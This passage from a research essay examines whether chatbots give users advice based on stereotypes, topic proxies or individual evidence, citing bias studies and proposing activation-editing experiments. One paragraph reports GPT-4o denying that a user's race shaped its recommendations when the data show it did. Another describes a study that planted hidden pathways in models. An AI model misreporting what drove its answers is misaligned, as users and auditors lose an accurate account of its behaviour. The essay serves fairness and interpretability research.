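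The pattern was weaker in PRISM. For Qwen's salary advice, the largest topic coefficient was $68 and the largest demographic coefficient was $54, and the concreteness of the language mattered more than either. PRISM's broad clusters may partly explain this, since a single cluster can contain both a luxury trip and a cheap one.

The Community Alignment Dataset also gives evidence that topics cause the differences. Most participants received their opening prompt at random, so those who began with luxury travel were probably much like those who began with a budget trip. Any systematic difference in the advice they received must therefore come from the prompt or the conversation that followed from it.

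### Large differences that involve no person

Job, education and experience are the attributes that matter for salary advice, and the question states them in the same words for every user. So if two users get advice $20,000 apart, the difference doesn't show that they were treated as individuals. A conversation about hotels is almost no help in judging what a public relations specialist with five years' experience should earn. If the researchers assigned the topic, the conversation isn't even evidence that the user likes hotels.

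The topic may instead have affected the advice through semantic leakage, with words about luxury making larger numbers more likely. The model would then have formed no impression of the user, category-based or individuated, however much its advice differed between users.

However, the regressions don't prove that this happened. They include the user's real demographics, while a stereotype works through the category that the model infers, whether or not it is correct. A model might infer from a luxury trip that the user is rich and expect rich people to earn more. Neither dataset includes users' income, so the regressions would count this stereotype's effect as an effect of topic. Stating the user's income after the conversation could help separate the explanations. If the topic works through inferred wealth, its effect on the recommended salary should shrink.

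*Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) shows another way irrelevant words can replace a stereotype. The researchers had models choose a pronoun for someone in a text. Without any context, the choices matched cultural gender stereotypes. When the researchers added a little uninformative context, the match weakened or disappeared, and features such as the gender of a pronoun for an unrelated person became the best predictors of the choice. The people in the texts weren't users, but the result shows that even a model with strong stereotypes may give answers that depend mainly on nearby words.

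In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of a demographic cue changing a model's answers when the model did not infer the matching category. They rewrote requests for medical, salary and legal advice in African American Language and also asked three models to infer the user's race. OLMo-2, a small open model, never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models. Its average outcome rose by 4 and 8 percent in two of the domains and fell by 8 percent in the third.

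OLMo-2 may still have formed an impression that asking about race didn't reveal. It could have taken the dialect as a sign of little education, or represented the user's race in its activations without reporting it. Probing for several attributes would strengthen the case. The finding does rule out the simplest account, that a racial cue can affect the model's advice only if the model can name the user's race.

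### How a topic becomes a proxy

Suppose 20 percent of women and 5 percent of men talk to a chatbot about sewing, and that talking about sewing lowers the salary it recommends by $2,000 for anyone. The average recommendation then falls by $400 for women and $100 for men. This creates a $300 gender gap, even though a woman and a man who both talk about sewing get the same recommendation.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found signs in PRISM that differences in what groups of users talk about can lead to differences in the advice they get. Younger users talked more about looking for a job, and those conversations were associated with lower recommended salaries, which helps explain why younger users were recommended slightly lower salaries. Users in Europe and the Americas talked more about pets, and people who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor, so the advice differed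 by region even for the same symptoms.

Adding topics to the regression reduced the influence of demographic features by an average of 15 percent. If topics explained all the group differences, the demographic coefficients should have fallen close to zero. The reduction was about 9 percent in PRISM, where users chose their topics, and 21 percent in the Community Alignment Dataset, where most openings were assigned. Topic should be a better proxy for demographics when users choose it, so one would expect the larger reduction in PRISM. The assigned topics were much more finely divided, which may have let them absorb more of the variation, and the regression's penalties can also shift influence between related predictors. Topic probably explains only some of the remaining differences between groups.

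If a model recommends a lower salary to a woman because she mentioned sewing, a proxy for gender, she loses as much money as if it had done so because of her gender. Hiding her gender from the model wouldn't help in this case, but removing the sewing conversation before the salary question would.

### Stronger cues

Studies that reveal a user's group more clearly have found larger effects. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked commercial and open chatbots to recommend American universities and neighborhoods. They varied three cues to the user's race: an explicit statement such as "keep in mind, I am Black", a reference to something associated with a group (such as an organization the user had volunteered for), and features of dialect. They then looked up the share of people at each recommended place who belonged to the user's group.

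Explicit statements of race had a strong effect on recommendations for all groups except White users. References to things associated with a group had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little or none. White users got similar recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, and requests without any cue already led to recommendations that suited them. This again suggests that the models' default user was White.

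After each model made its recommendations, the researchers asked whether the user's race had influenced them. When GPT-4o's answer was yes, the neighborhoods it had recommended to Black users were 35.6 percent Black on average, compared with 12.5 percent for requests without a racial cue. When its answer was no, the figure was still 15.9 percent. A denial is therefore poor evidence that a category had no effect, though the model may have no way to check how it produced its earlier answer.

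The strong effect of explicit statements is good evidence that a category can change advice, but weaker evidence of an unwanted stereotype, because someone who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" is asking the model to use that information. How the model uses it matters more. The neighborhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained 7.8 percent of the Black population of the three cities in the study, compared with over half for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama's narrow selection looks more like the use of a group prototype, since Black residents of these cities live in a much wider range of places.

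References to things associated with a group are harder to interpret. Volunteering for an organization that serves Black communities hints at a user's race, but it also reveals something about the user's interests. Its name may directly prompt the model to name neighborhoods where the organization works. A neighborhood recommendation could therefore come from a stereotype, from evidence about the individual, or from semantic leakage.

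Tonneau and colleagues measured how often three models inferred a user's group from different cues. When a note stated that the user was Black, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.2 inferred this more than 99 percent of the time and OLMo-2 did so 65 percent of the time. For dialect, the rates were 14.5 percent for Llama and 9.7 percent for GPT-5.2. For first names, the rates ranged from under 5 to about 36 percent, depending on the model and the list of names. Given earlier conversations by Black users, every model made the correct inference less than 2 percent of the time.

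These rates can explain much of the disagreement between studies. GPT-5.2's salary advice differed by $1,239 between users it inferred were Black and users it inferred were White. Suppose that this is the full effect of the category, and that a conversation raises the probability that the model infers "Black" by 2 percentage points. The expected change is then 0.02 × $1,239, or about $25. If the user stated their race, the effect would be almost 50 times as large, even though the stereotype is the same. Such rare inferences would be unlikely to produce the $342 gaps in real conversations, although a group may affect the advice even when the model assigns it some probability but wouldn't name it.

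Tonneau and colleagues also found that inferred race predicted answers better than the race the cue was meant to signal. This fits the idea that categories affect advice once a model has inferred them. But inferred race also identifies the prompts with the strongest cues, mostly the explicit statements, so its larger coefficient may partly reflect the wording of those statements. Inferred race made no significant difference to GPT-5.2's medical and legal advice.

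Different cues to the same group often didn't change the answers in the same direction, which is evidence against a single inferred category being responsible. The three models and three kinds of advice give nine combinations, and in eight of them Black users appeared to get higher outcomes with at least one cue and lower outcomes with another. The same was true of gender. Answers to Black and White users with the same type of cue were much more alike than answers to users of the same race with different types of cue. The reading level of the prompt, which varied between cues, was a significant predictor in all nine combinations.

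*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues to a user's group in seven models. The models' average answers were highly correlated across cues, but the differences between groups depended on the cue, and explicit mentions of the group led to more bias than subtler cues. An experiment that states the user's group can therefore overestimate how much that category affects answers in ordinary conversations, where the model may never infer it.

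### Small effects and significant ones

Cue strength can't explain the apparent conflict with Kearney and colleagues, who also used PRISM conversations. They reported that models are extremely sensitive to users' identity. In some domains, Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B changed their answers to over half the questions depending on the user's group.

The studies' results differ mostly because they measured change differently. For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues recorded the probability of each answer, while Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded the answer the model gave. If the probability of "yes" is 0.70 for one group and 0.67 for another, only the first method can detect the difference, because "yes" is the more likely answer for both groups. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where small influences are easiest to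 see.

Kearney and colleagues' sensitivity score counts how many questions show a statistically significant difference, and with thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be significant. In salary advice, which both studies measured in dollars, the largest gap in Kearney and colleagues' study was just over $400, well within the range that Neplenbroek and colleagues found. The gaps don't all fit the usual stereotypes, since Llama3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men, though non-White users got lower recommendations than White users.

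The studies disagree more about the cause. Kearney and colleagues attribute the differences to hidden inferences about users' identity. They controlled for the type of conversation (unguided, about values or about something controversial), but not for its specific topic. They also acknowledge that they didn't analyze which features of the conversations mattered and that some users may have stated their identity outright. Their results show that advice differs slightly between groups, but either a stereotype or a proxy could produce that difference.

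### Stereotypes in recent commercial models

Small tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 in August 2026 suggest that a model can have strong stereotypes without applying them to its user. When asked to invent characters, the models made surgeons and chief executives men, and nurses and assistants women. In stories about people identified only by name, José earned around $42,000 and Wei around $111,000. Giskard's *StereoTales* also found more than 1,500 significant stereotypes in over 650,000 stories written by 23 models in ten languages.

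When users named José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for all of them. Signing a request with a woman's name didn't change the advice either, although including "I am a woman" in the same request did. All 40 responses to users with chest symptoms advised them to take the symptoms seriously, whatever their name.

In another test, one user mentioned Aspen and boarding school over several messages, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same salary question. Gemini recommended about $147,500 to the first user and $145,000 to the second. When later asked to estimate each user's current income, Gemini put the first at $800,000 to $1 million and the second at about $85,000. Claude showed a similar pattern.

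The small difference in Gemini's salary advice doesn't show that training taught it to suppress a stereotype. Gemini may have inferred the users' incomes only when asked, after it had already given the advice. Even if it inferred their class earlier and set it aside, that would be sensible, because an employer's pay for a job depends little on the applicant's family wealth. In three small open models, by contrast, steering towards higher socioeconomic status raised recommended salaries by 141 percent, but steering can be far stronger than anything a user writes.

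Subtle cues had more effect on questions of taste. Including a smiling emoji in a request for a book led to more romance recommendations, while a blunt request led to more science fiction and thrillers. The models later said that the user who included the emoji was probably a woman. Travel recommendations emphasized safety and wellness for users who seemed feminine, and adventure and nightlife for users who seemed masculine. The emoji could also suggest lighter books directly, without any inference about gender. Repeating the emoji request with a user who says he is a man would help separate the two explanations.

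The pattern may arise because training discourages models from using group membership where this would look like discrimination, as in salary or medical advice, but allows it where it looks like personalization. GPT-5.2's salary advice in Tonneau and colleagues' study doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since it varied with inferred race. The August tests used few prompts and could easily have missed differences of a thousand dollars or so.

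### Instructions and emotions in place of motive

The type of question seems to affect whether a category matters, somewhat as Nadia's goals affected how closely she looked at Walter. An instruction is the closest counterpart to such a goal that researchers can easily test.

Neplenbroek and colleagues tried one with Llama and Qwen. A system prompt told the models to reflect on biases that could arise from inferred or stated user characteristics, and to give fair advice. The table shows its effect on PRISM conversations:

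| Domain | Significant group differences, before | After | Average gap, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 16 | 9 | 0.72 points | 0.60 points |
| Benefits | 15 | 14 | 2.16 points | 2.42 points |
| Salary | 18 | 18 | $334 | $336 |

The instruction helped somewhat with politics and had almost no effect on the salary gap. This would make sense if the gap comes from topics, because a model can't correct for a user characteristic that played no part in its answer. But it would also make sense if a stereotype affected the answer in a way the instruction couldn't prevent.

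The instruction to be fair may also have failed because the PRISM conversations contained little evidence about what a user should earn, and the instruction did not add any. In Neuberg and Fiske's study of people, depending on someone likewise made no difference to participants' impressions of him when they knew only his label. The instruction might have more effect in a conversation where the user has described managing a budget and a schedule.

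Prompts that direct a model to evidence about the user seem to work better than prompts that forbid it to use a category. Reminding models to consider a user's stated preferences made them follow those preferences more often. An instruction to ignore demographics sometimes increased stereotyping in the movie recommendations that Yan and colleagues studied. The first result resembles the effect of motive in people, but the reminder specifies which information to use, whereas Nadia's grade only gave her a reason to look for information.

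Studies have found that anger makes people rely more on stereotypes when judging others, and that sadness makes them weigh the evidence more carefully. *Sparks of Rationality* tested this in Qwen3-4B with its vignettes about people accused of misconduct. The researchers induced anger or sadness by describing the emotion in a prompt or by steering the model's activations. Neither emotion reliably changed how often the model's verdicts matched the stereotype.

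The methods for inducing emotion did affect the model in other tasks. For instance, when a prompt induced fear, the model almost never chose to gamble. Emotion may have had no effect on stereotyping because the model wrote out its reasoning before every verdict. Anger and sadness are thought to affect stereotyping in people by changing how much they deliberate, but the model deliberated in every condition. A closer counterpart to the human experiments would vary how much the model reasons before it advises a user, and test whether more reasoning makes the advice depend more on what that user has said.

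## Measurements that would place a model on the continuum

Studies of language models have varied the user's category, the topic of conversation and occasionally the evidence about the individual, but apparently never all three independently. Varying them independently could distinguish category-based answers from individuated ones, and both from answers that merely follow the words in the conversation. Researchers can compare answers from any chatbot, but they need access to the network to edit its activations.

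### What each kind of model would do

Suppose Walter is now a chatbot's user. He tells it about the programming exercises he has done and asks it to choose the difficulty of the next one, from 0 to 100, where the best choice equals his skill. The model's choice then shows its estimate of his skill.

| Change or measurement | Category-based | Individuated | Driven by context alone |
|---|---|---|---|
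| Category label: Walter gives his age as 22 instead of 72 | Difficulty changes to suit a typical 22-year-old | Little change once he has described his work | Similar change if the age belongs to someone else he mentions |
| Diagnostic evidence: his exercise scores | Little change, unless the scores suggest another category | Changes according to how much the scores reveal about his skill | Similar change if the scores belong to another student |
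| Amount of evidence | The gap between age groups stays the same | The gap shrinks with each new exercise | Repeating one score has the same effect as reporting new ones |
| New facts about Walter | Predictions match his group's average | Predictions beat the group's average, and get worse if the model reads another old man's conversation instead | Predictions succeed only where the answer resembles words already in the conversation |
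| Unrelated request: a walking route | A short, flat route because of his age | A route that depends on what he has said about walking | A route that changes with words from the programming chat |

A single row can be misleading because a category-based model may not react to a label if its default user already belongs to that category, as may have happened with White users in the study by Yan and colleagues. A model may also fail to infer the category from a weak cue, as Tonneau and colleagues found with names and dialect, so the basic experiment should state the user's age outright.

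Recategorization can also look like individuation. If the model classifies Walter as a retired programmer, its predictions about him will be more accurate than predictions based on the average old man. To test for this, the researcher can replace his conversation with one from another retired programmer. A model that had only recategorized Walter would predict new facts about him equally well from either conversation.

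### Crossing category, evidence and topic

The basic experiment uses eight versions of one conversation. The user, Walter, gives his age as 72 or 22, reports four exercise scores that average 80 or 40, and chats beforehand about gardening or video games. All other words stay the same, because unrelated differences between conversations can change an answer far more than a category does. The researcher would repeat this with many scripts so the result doesn't depend on one phrasing.

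The answers in this table are invented. The last column gives the best estimates for a class where older students average 40 and younger students average 60, and where four exercises should get an evidence weight of 0.5.

| Age | Average score | Answer after gardening | Answer after video games | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 80 | 45 | 49 | 60 |
| 72 | 40 | 35 | 39 | 40 |
| 22 | 80 | 66 | 70 | 70 |
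| 22 | 40 | 56 | 60 | 50 |

On average, changing the age moves this model's answer by 21 points, changing the scores moves it by 10, and changing the topic moves it by 4. The best estimates would move by 10, 20 and 0 points respectively, assuming hobbies are unrelated to skill among people of the same age. The model therefore relies too much on age and too little on Walter's work.

The 4-point effect of the topic has two possible explanations, and we can't tell from the model's answers alone which is right. Words about gardening may lower the number directly, or they may make the model treat the user as older than he says he is. The second is possible because stereotypical topics changed the probes' predictions in *Reading Between the Prompts* even after users had stated their category.

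Crossing the factors also shows whether one changes the effect of another. In the table, better scores raise the answer by 10 points at both ages. If they raised it by 10 points for a 22-year-old but only 4 for a 72-year-old, the model would be giving less weight to older users' work.

Yan and colleagues tested whether pairs of categories interact. In Llama-3-8B, cues that the user was Black rather than White raised the share of movies stereotypical of a racial group by 0.26 when other cues suggested a woman, but by only 0.10 when they suggested a man. Few interactions were this clear, and only 12 of 405 were statistically significant. However, two cues together changed the recommendations 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of their separate effects. Experiments that vary only age or only scores may therefore poorly predict what happens when a user reveals both.

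### Estimating the evidence weight

A model's evidence weight is the change in its answer divided by the change in the person's average score. In the invented example, the weight is 10/40, or 0.25, half the ideal weight.

The gap between age groups gives a second estimate. Suppose the same model, told only the user's age, chooses 36 for a 72-year-old and 64 for a 22-year-old, a gap of 28 points. If it then gives the scores a weight of w, the gap should shrink to (1 − w) × 28. If the gap shrinks to 21, w is again 0.25.

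The two estimates disagree if the model interprets the same work differently depending on the user's age. If it marks an older user's code down by 10 points, the gap becomes 0.75 × 28 + 0.25 × 10, or 23.5, which implies a weight of 0.16, while the first method still gives 0.25. To test for this, users would have to submit code instead of scores, because a score of 80 leaves little to interpret.

The researcher can also correct each fault separately to see which matters more. For a 72-year-old who averages 80, the model's answer averages 47 across topics, and the best estimate is 60. Replacing the model's group average of 36 with the true average of 40, while keeping its weight of 0.25, would raise the answer to 50. Using the ideal weight but keeping the group average of 36 would raise it to 58, so most of the error comes from the weight.

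Some of the apparent weight may come from copying, since a conversation full of 80s could make a number near 80 more likely regardless of who earned the scores. As a control, Walter can report the scores of another student whose exercises he has been marking. If raising that student's average from 40 to 80 raises Walter's difficulty by 6 points, copying accounts for 0.15 of the 0.25, leaving 0.10 for evidence about Walter. This subtraction assumes the model copies equally in both cases.

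The weight should also rise with the number of exercises n. Another way to write the ideal weight is n/(n + k), where k is the variance of the noise divided by the variance within the group. It is also the number of exercises at which the person's work and the category count equally. In Walter's class, k is 400/100, or 4. The table compares the ideal with two invented models, of which model A is the one from the example:

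| Exercises | Ideal weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

After one exercise, model A seems more individuated than model B, but after sixteen it is much more category-based. Model B's weights all fit a k of 9. It moves along the continuum as it should, but too slowly, at a rate that would be right if the exercises were less reliable or old men more alike than they are. No single k fits model A, because its weight doesn't respond to the amount of evidence. A researcher who measured the weight only once would miss this difference.

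For a real class, records from a programming course could supply the averages, variation and noise. Asking the model for its own estimates of these would also help, since a model can weigh evidence correctly given its beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong.

Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to weight evidence nearly ideally. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg trained some to combine the results of several invented studies into one estimate. The ideal weight for each study depended on how much the true effects differed between studies, which the networks had to infer. On data like their training data, all but the smallest came within 3 percent of the error of an ideal estimator that knew this variation. When Garg made random noise the main reason the results differed, their error was 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal. A test of a chatbot should therefore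 vary the reliability of the evidence, for example by using both short quizzes and long exams.

### Removing the category

If a model's activations are accessible, a researcher can remove the category and see what remains. The steps would be:

1. Find the direction that separates older from younger users, using conversations on other topics.
2. Remove that direction while the model reads the test conversations and answers.
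3. Train a new probe on the edited activations to check that it can't recover the user's age.
4. Train another probe to check that the edited activations still contain information about the user's work, and compare it with the wording floor.
5. Repeat the experiment with the eight versions.

Suppose the effect of age falls from 21 points to 1, while the effect of the scores stays at 10. Then information about the individual is still present and still affects the answers. The model still gives the scores a weight of only 0.25, but the rest now goes to an average that is the same for everyone. If the effect of the topic also stays at 4 points, it probably doesn't depend on inferred age.

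If the effects of age and scores both disappear, the model may have been using age to interpret the scores. The edit may also have damaged the model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran into this problem when they tried to remove race and gender from models that screened job applicants. In early tests, setting these directions to zero left some models unable to give valid answers. They therefore moved the activations to the midpoint between the two groups:

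h + (b − v · h)v

Here v is the unit-length direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average values along it. Before this edit, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, favoring Black and female applicants. Afterwards, the difference was usually under 1 point and always below 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than 0.5 percent for two models and by 1 to 3.7 percent for the Gemma-3 models.

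Yan and colleagues used two controls to check whether their edits damaged the model. In one test, subtracting a race direction from Qwen3-8B lowered the share of race-stereotyped movies by 0.128, while subtracting a random direction changed it by only 0.001. MMLU scores fell by at most 2.8 points. However, these edits subtracted five times the component along the direction, which leaves −4 times the original and pushes the model the opposite way. Exact removal, which subtracts the component once, lowered MMLU scores by at most 0.6 points and is a better test of what the model does without the category.

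A model may still use a category even if its answers stay the same after the edit, because it may store the category in several places and the edit may have missed some. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for neurons linked to race in three models that read clinical notes and toxic statements. Reversing and amplifying the effect of these neurons changed some biased predictions, but substantial bias remained.

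The new probe in step 3 checks for such redundancy. It should include a nonlinear classifier, because a linear one can fail even if the information remains in another form. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that removing too little can create a false sense of protection, and that an attribute can be entangled with content the task needs. For instance, a direction for age might include the vocabulary of retirement, and removing that direction could erase the fact that Walter used to write payroll software.

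Testing the direction on a different kind of cue helps check whether it is entangled with other features. Karvonen and Marks took their directions from a synthetic dataset, but the edit also reduced bias when a college affiliation was the only hint of an applicant's race. Words specific to the synthetic dataset can't easily explain that reduction.

A researcher can also try to remove the information about the individual. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) does something close to this. It switches off attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw on earlier tokens, and measures how much switching off each one lowers the probability the model assigns to a reference answer written for a particular user. A large drop means the head contributes to personalized answers, but the head might carry only the user's category, or the model might need it for any fluent text. Repeating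 the measurement with another old man's history, and with no history, would help separate these explanations.

### Swapping two users of the same category

Suppose Harold is also 72, but his scores average 40 instead of Walter's 80. Across topics, the invented model chooses an average difficulty of 47 for Walter and 37 for Harold. A researcher can use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. While the model answers Walter, the researcher replaces its activations in one layer, at the last token of his request, with those from Harold's conversation.

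If those activations carry evidence about the individual, Walter's difficulty should fall towards 37. If it doesn't change, the model may be treating both users simply as old men. That inference holds only if the evidence about Harold calls for a different answer. If Harold had also averaged 80, even a fully individuated model would give the same answer after the swap.

The researcher should first measure how much the answer changes when Harold's whole conversation replaces Walter's. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows why. Robbani had Mistral-7B predict how demographic groups would answer survey questions, and swapped activations between groups. Copying one to three attention heads had no effect, but even replacing the entire identity in the prompt changed the predictions by less than 2 percent of their average error, so the smaller swap had almost no effect to transfer.

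In the invented example, replacing the whole conversation changes the answer by 10 points. If swapping one layer's activations lowers Walter's difficulty from 47 to 39, the swap transfers 8 of those points, or 80 percent of the difference. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) calculates a similar ratio from next-word probabilities and swaps in both directions. It treats ratios far above 1 as a sign of strong influence. With two users, however, a swap that changes the answer more than replacing the whole conversation does would suggest that it had disrupted the model.

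An answer may also stay the same after a swap because other layers or tokens still hold Walter's evidence. Robbani changed one layer at a time and acknowledges that redundant encoding could explain some of the null results. One control is to swap several layers at once. Another, used in *Represented but misread* (2026), is to steer the model along the direction in which its own answers vary. If even this steering has no effect at the chosen layer, a failed swap there is not evidence about how the model represents users.

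A change in the answer can also be misleading, because in late layers the last token may already encode the number the model is about to write. The swap may then transfer "37" without any impression of Harold. To rule this out, Harold's conversation can end with a different request, such as one for a book recommendation. If Walter's difficulty still falls towards 37, the activations must carry something about Harold that the model can apply to a new question.

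Differences in wording are another problem. Yan and colleagues measured how two cues changed the activations separately, then tested how well those changes could reconstruct the change from both cues together. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, the average was 0.646 with cues from the same conversation and 0.095 with cues from another conversation in the same category. Two users in the same category can therefore have very different activations, but much of the difference may come from what they talked about. Swapping in activations from a paraphrase of Walter's own conversation would show how much wording matters, because his difficulty should stay at 47.

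A swap that changes an answer hasn't necessarily transferred the other person's characteristics, so the direction of the change also needs checking. When Robbani swapped a single head that represented groups accurately, predictions for combinations of race and religion moved away from the target group's real answers. In all 12 pairs of groups, the predictions were worse than when Robbani swapped a random head.

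Holmov and colleagues have come closest to transferring a user model. They translated the 128 numbers that summarize a user in one language model into the format of another and inserted them there. When the two models had disagreed about the user, the second adopted the first one's answer 53 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a random translation. But they scored only fixed attributes such as gender and income, so the result doesn't show whether the numbers distinguish two users with the same attributes.

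### Testing whether the category comes first

Swaps can also show at which layer information reaches the point where the model answers. The researcher would make two kinds of swap at every layer, one replacing Walter with a 22-year-old who has the same scores and the other replacing him with Harold, whose scores differ. If the age swap starts to change the answer at layer 10 and the score swap at layer 16, the result is consistent with a model that categorizes first.

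Age might also come first because it is easier to read. A user states it in one phrase, while the model has to combine four scores to get the individuating evidence. The control is to reverse the difficulty, so that the model has to infer age from several hints but gets the individuating evidence in one statement, such as "I passed the advanced exam". If categories have priority, age should still come first.

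Even then, the category might not influence how the model interprets the evidence. To check, the researcher would remove age from the early layers and see whether the model interprets an ambiguous piece of code differently. Kunda and Thagard's theory predicts effects in both directions, so the researcher would also try the reverse edit.

Comparing many layers creates false positives, because one of them will have the largest effect by chance. Robbani swapped activations at each of 32 layers for six pairs of attributes, such as age and political party. After correction for the number of layers, the effect at the best layer was not significant for any pair. At layer 11, which Robbani had chosen beforehand, the effect was clear for one pair, race and political ideology. Researchers should therefore choose layers in advance or correct for the number tested.

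Yan and colleagues' method is one way to choose them. They ran each model on a conversation with demographic cues and on a matched neutral one, then copied one layer's activations from the first into the second. They scored the layer with

1 − D(patched, cued) / D(neutral, cued)

where D measures how much two sets of next-word probabilities differ. A score of 0 means that the copy did nothing, and 1 means that the neutral conversation now led to the same probabilities as the cued one. This is a form of causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In this case, the effect could come from the topic of the cues as well as from a category, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge.

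The test across turns varies whether Walter's age comes before or after his exercises. If an early category affects how the model interprets later evidence, the model should choose a lower difficulty for him when he states his age first. The control swaps the order of two personal facts. The researcher asks for the difficulty in a separate copy of the conversation after each turn, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

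### Right answers from edited activations

Even a successful edit may work in a way the model never uses by itself. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), many common editing methods push activations outside their natural range. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test the consequences. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but an edit could switch them on.

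In one task, the models chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen trained edits to the models' activations to switch the pronoun. When the planted pathways were of the more visible kinds, 81 to 100 percent of the successful edits got most of their effect from them. On this task, two standard measures of how far edited activations are from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying the successful edits that depended on a planted pathway.

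Liu and Chen's better test limits neurons after the edit to the range of activity they show in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the edit stops working, it probably relied on unnatural activity. The test was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits failed the test. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent failed in one grammar task with a restricted type of trained edit.

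For user models, this favors direct swaps between real conversations over edits that researchers have trained to produce a particular answer. Holmov and colleagues' maps are trained edits, so the 78 percent of answers that the maps flipped would be a good case for Liu and Chen's test.

### Tests that researchers have run

Several parts of the experiment exist already, but they come from different studies. The table lists the closest work for each test:

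| Test | Closest work | Still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing category, evidence and topic | Yan and colleagues crossed two categories of user; *Reading Between the Prompts* crossed a stated category with topics | Adding diagnostic evidence about the user |
| Comparing the evidence weight with the ideal | Samanta and colleagues compared models with Bayes' rule, including on a user's movie ratings | Using a social category with a known average and variation |
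| Removing the category | Yan and colleagues removed directions for race, gender and age in conversations with simulated users | Probing again afterwards, and checking that personal evidence still counts |
| Swapping users of the same category | Robbani swapped activations between groups of simulated survey respondents | Swapping two chatbot users who differ only in their evidence |
| Order across layers | Yan and colleagues located the layers where cues affect recommendations | Comparing those layers with the ones where personal evidence takes effect |
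| Order across turns | *Reading Between the Prompts* measured user representations after one, three and six rounds | Stating the category after the evidence |

The experiment with eight versions needs no access to activations, so researchers could run it on the leading commercial models. The internal tests would have to start with models whose weights are public. They are worth running only where the answers already show an effect of age or scores, since otherwise an edit would have no effect to remove or transfer.
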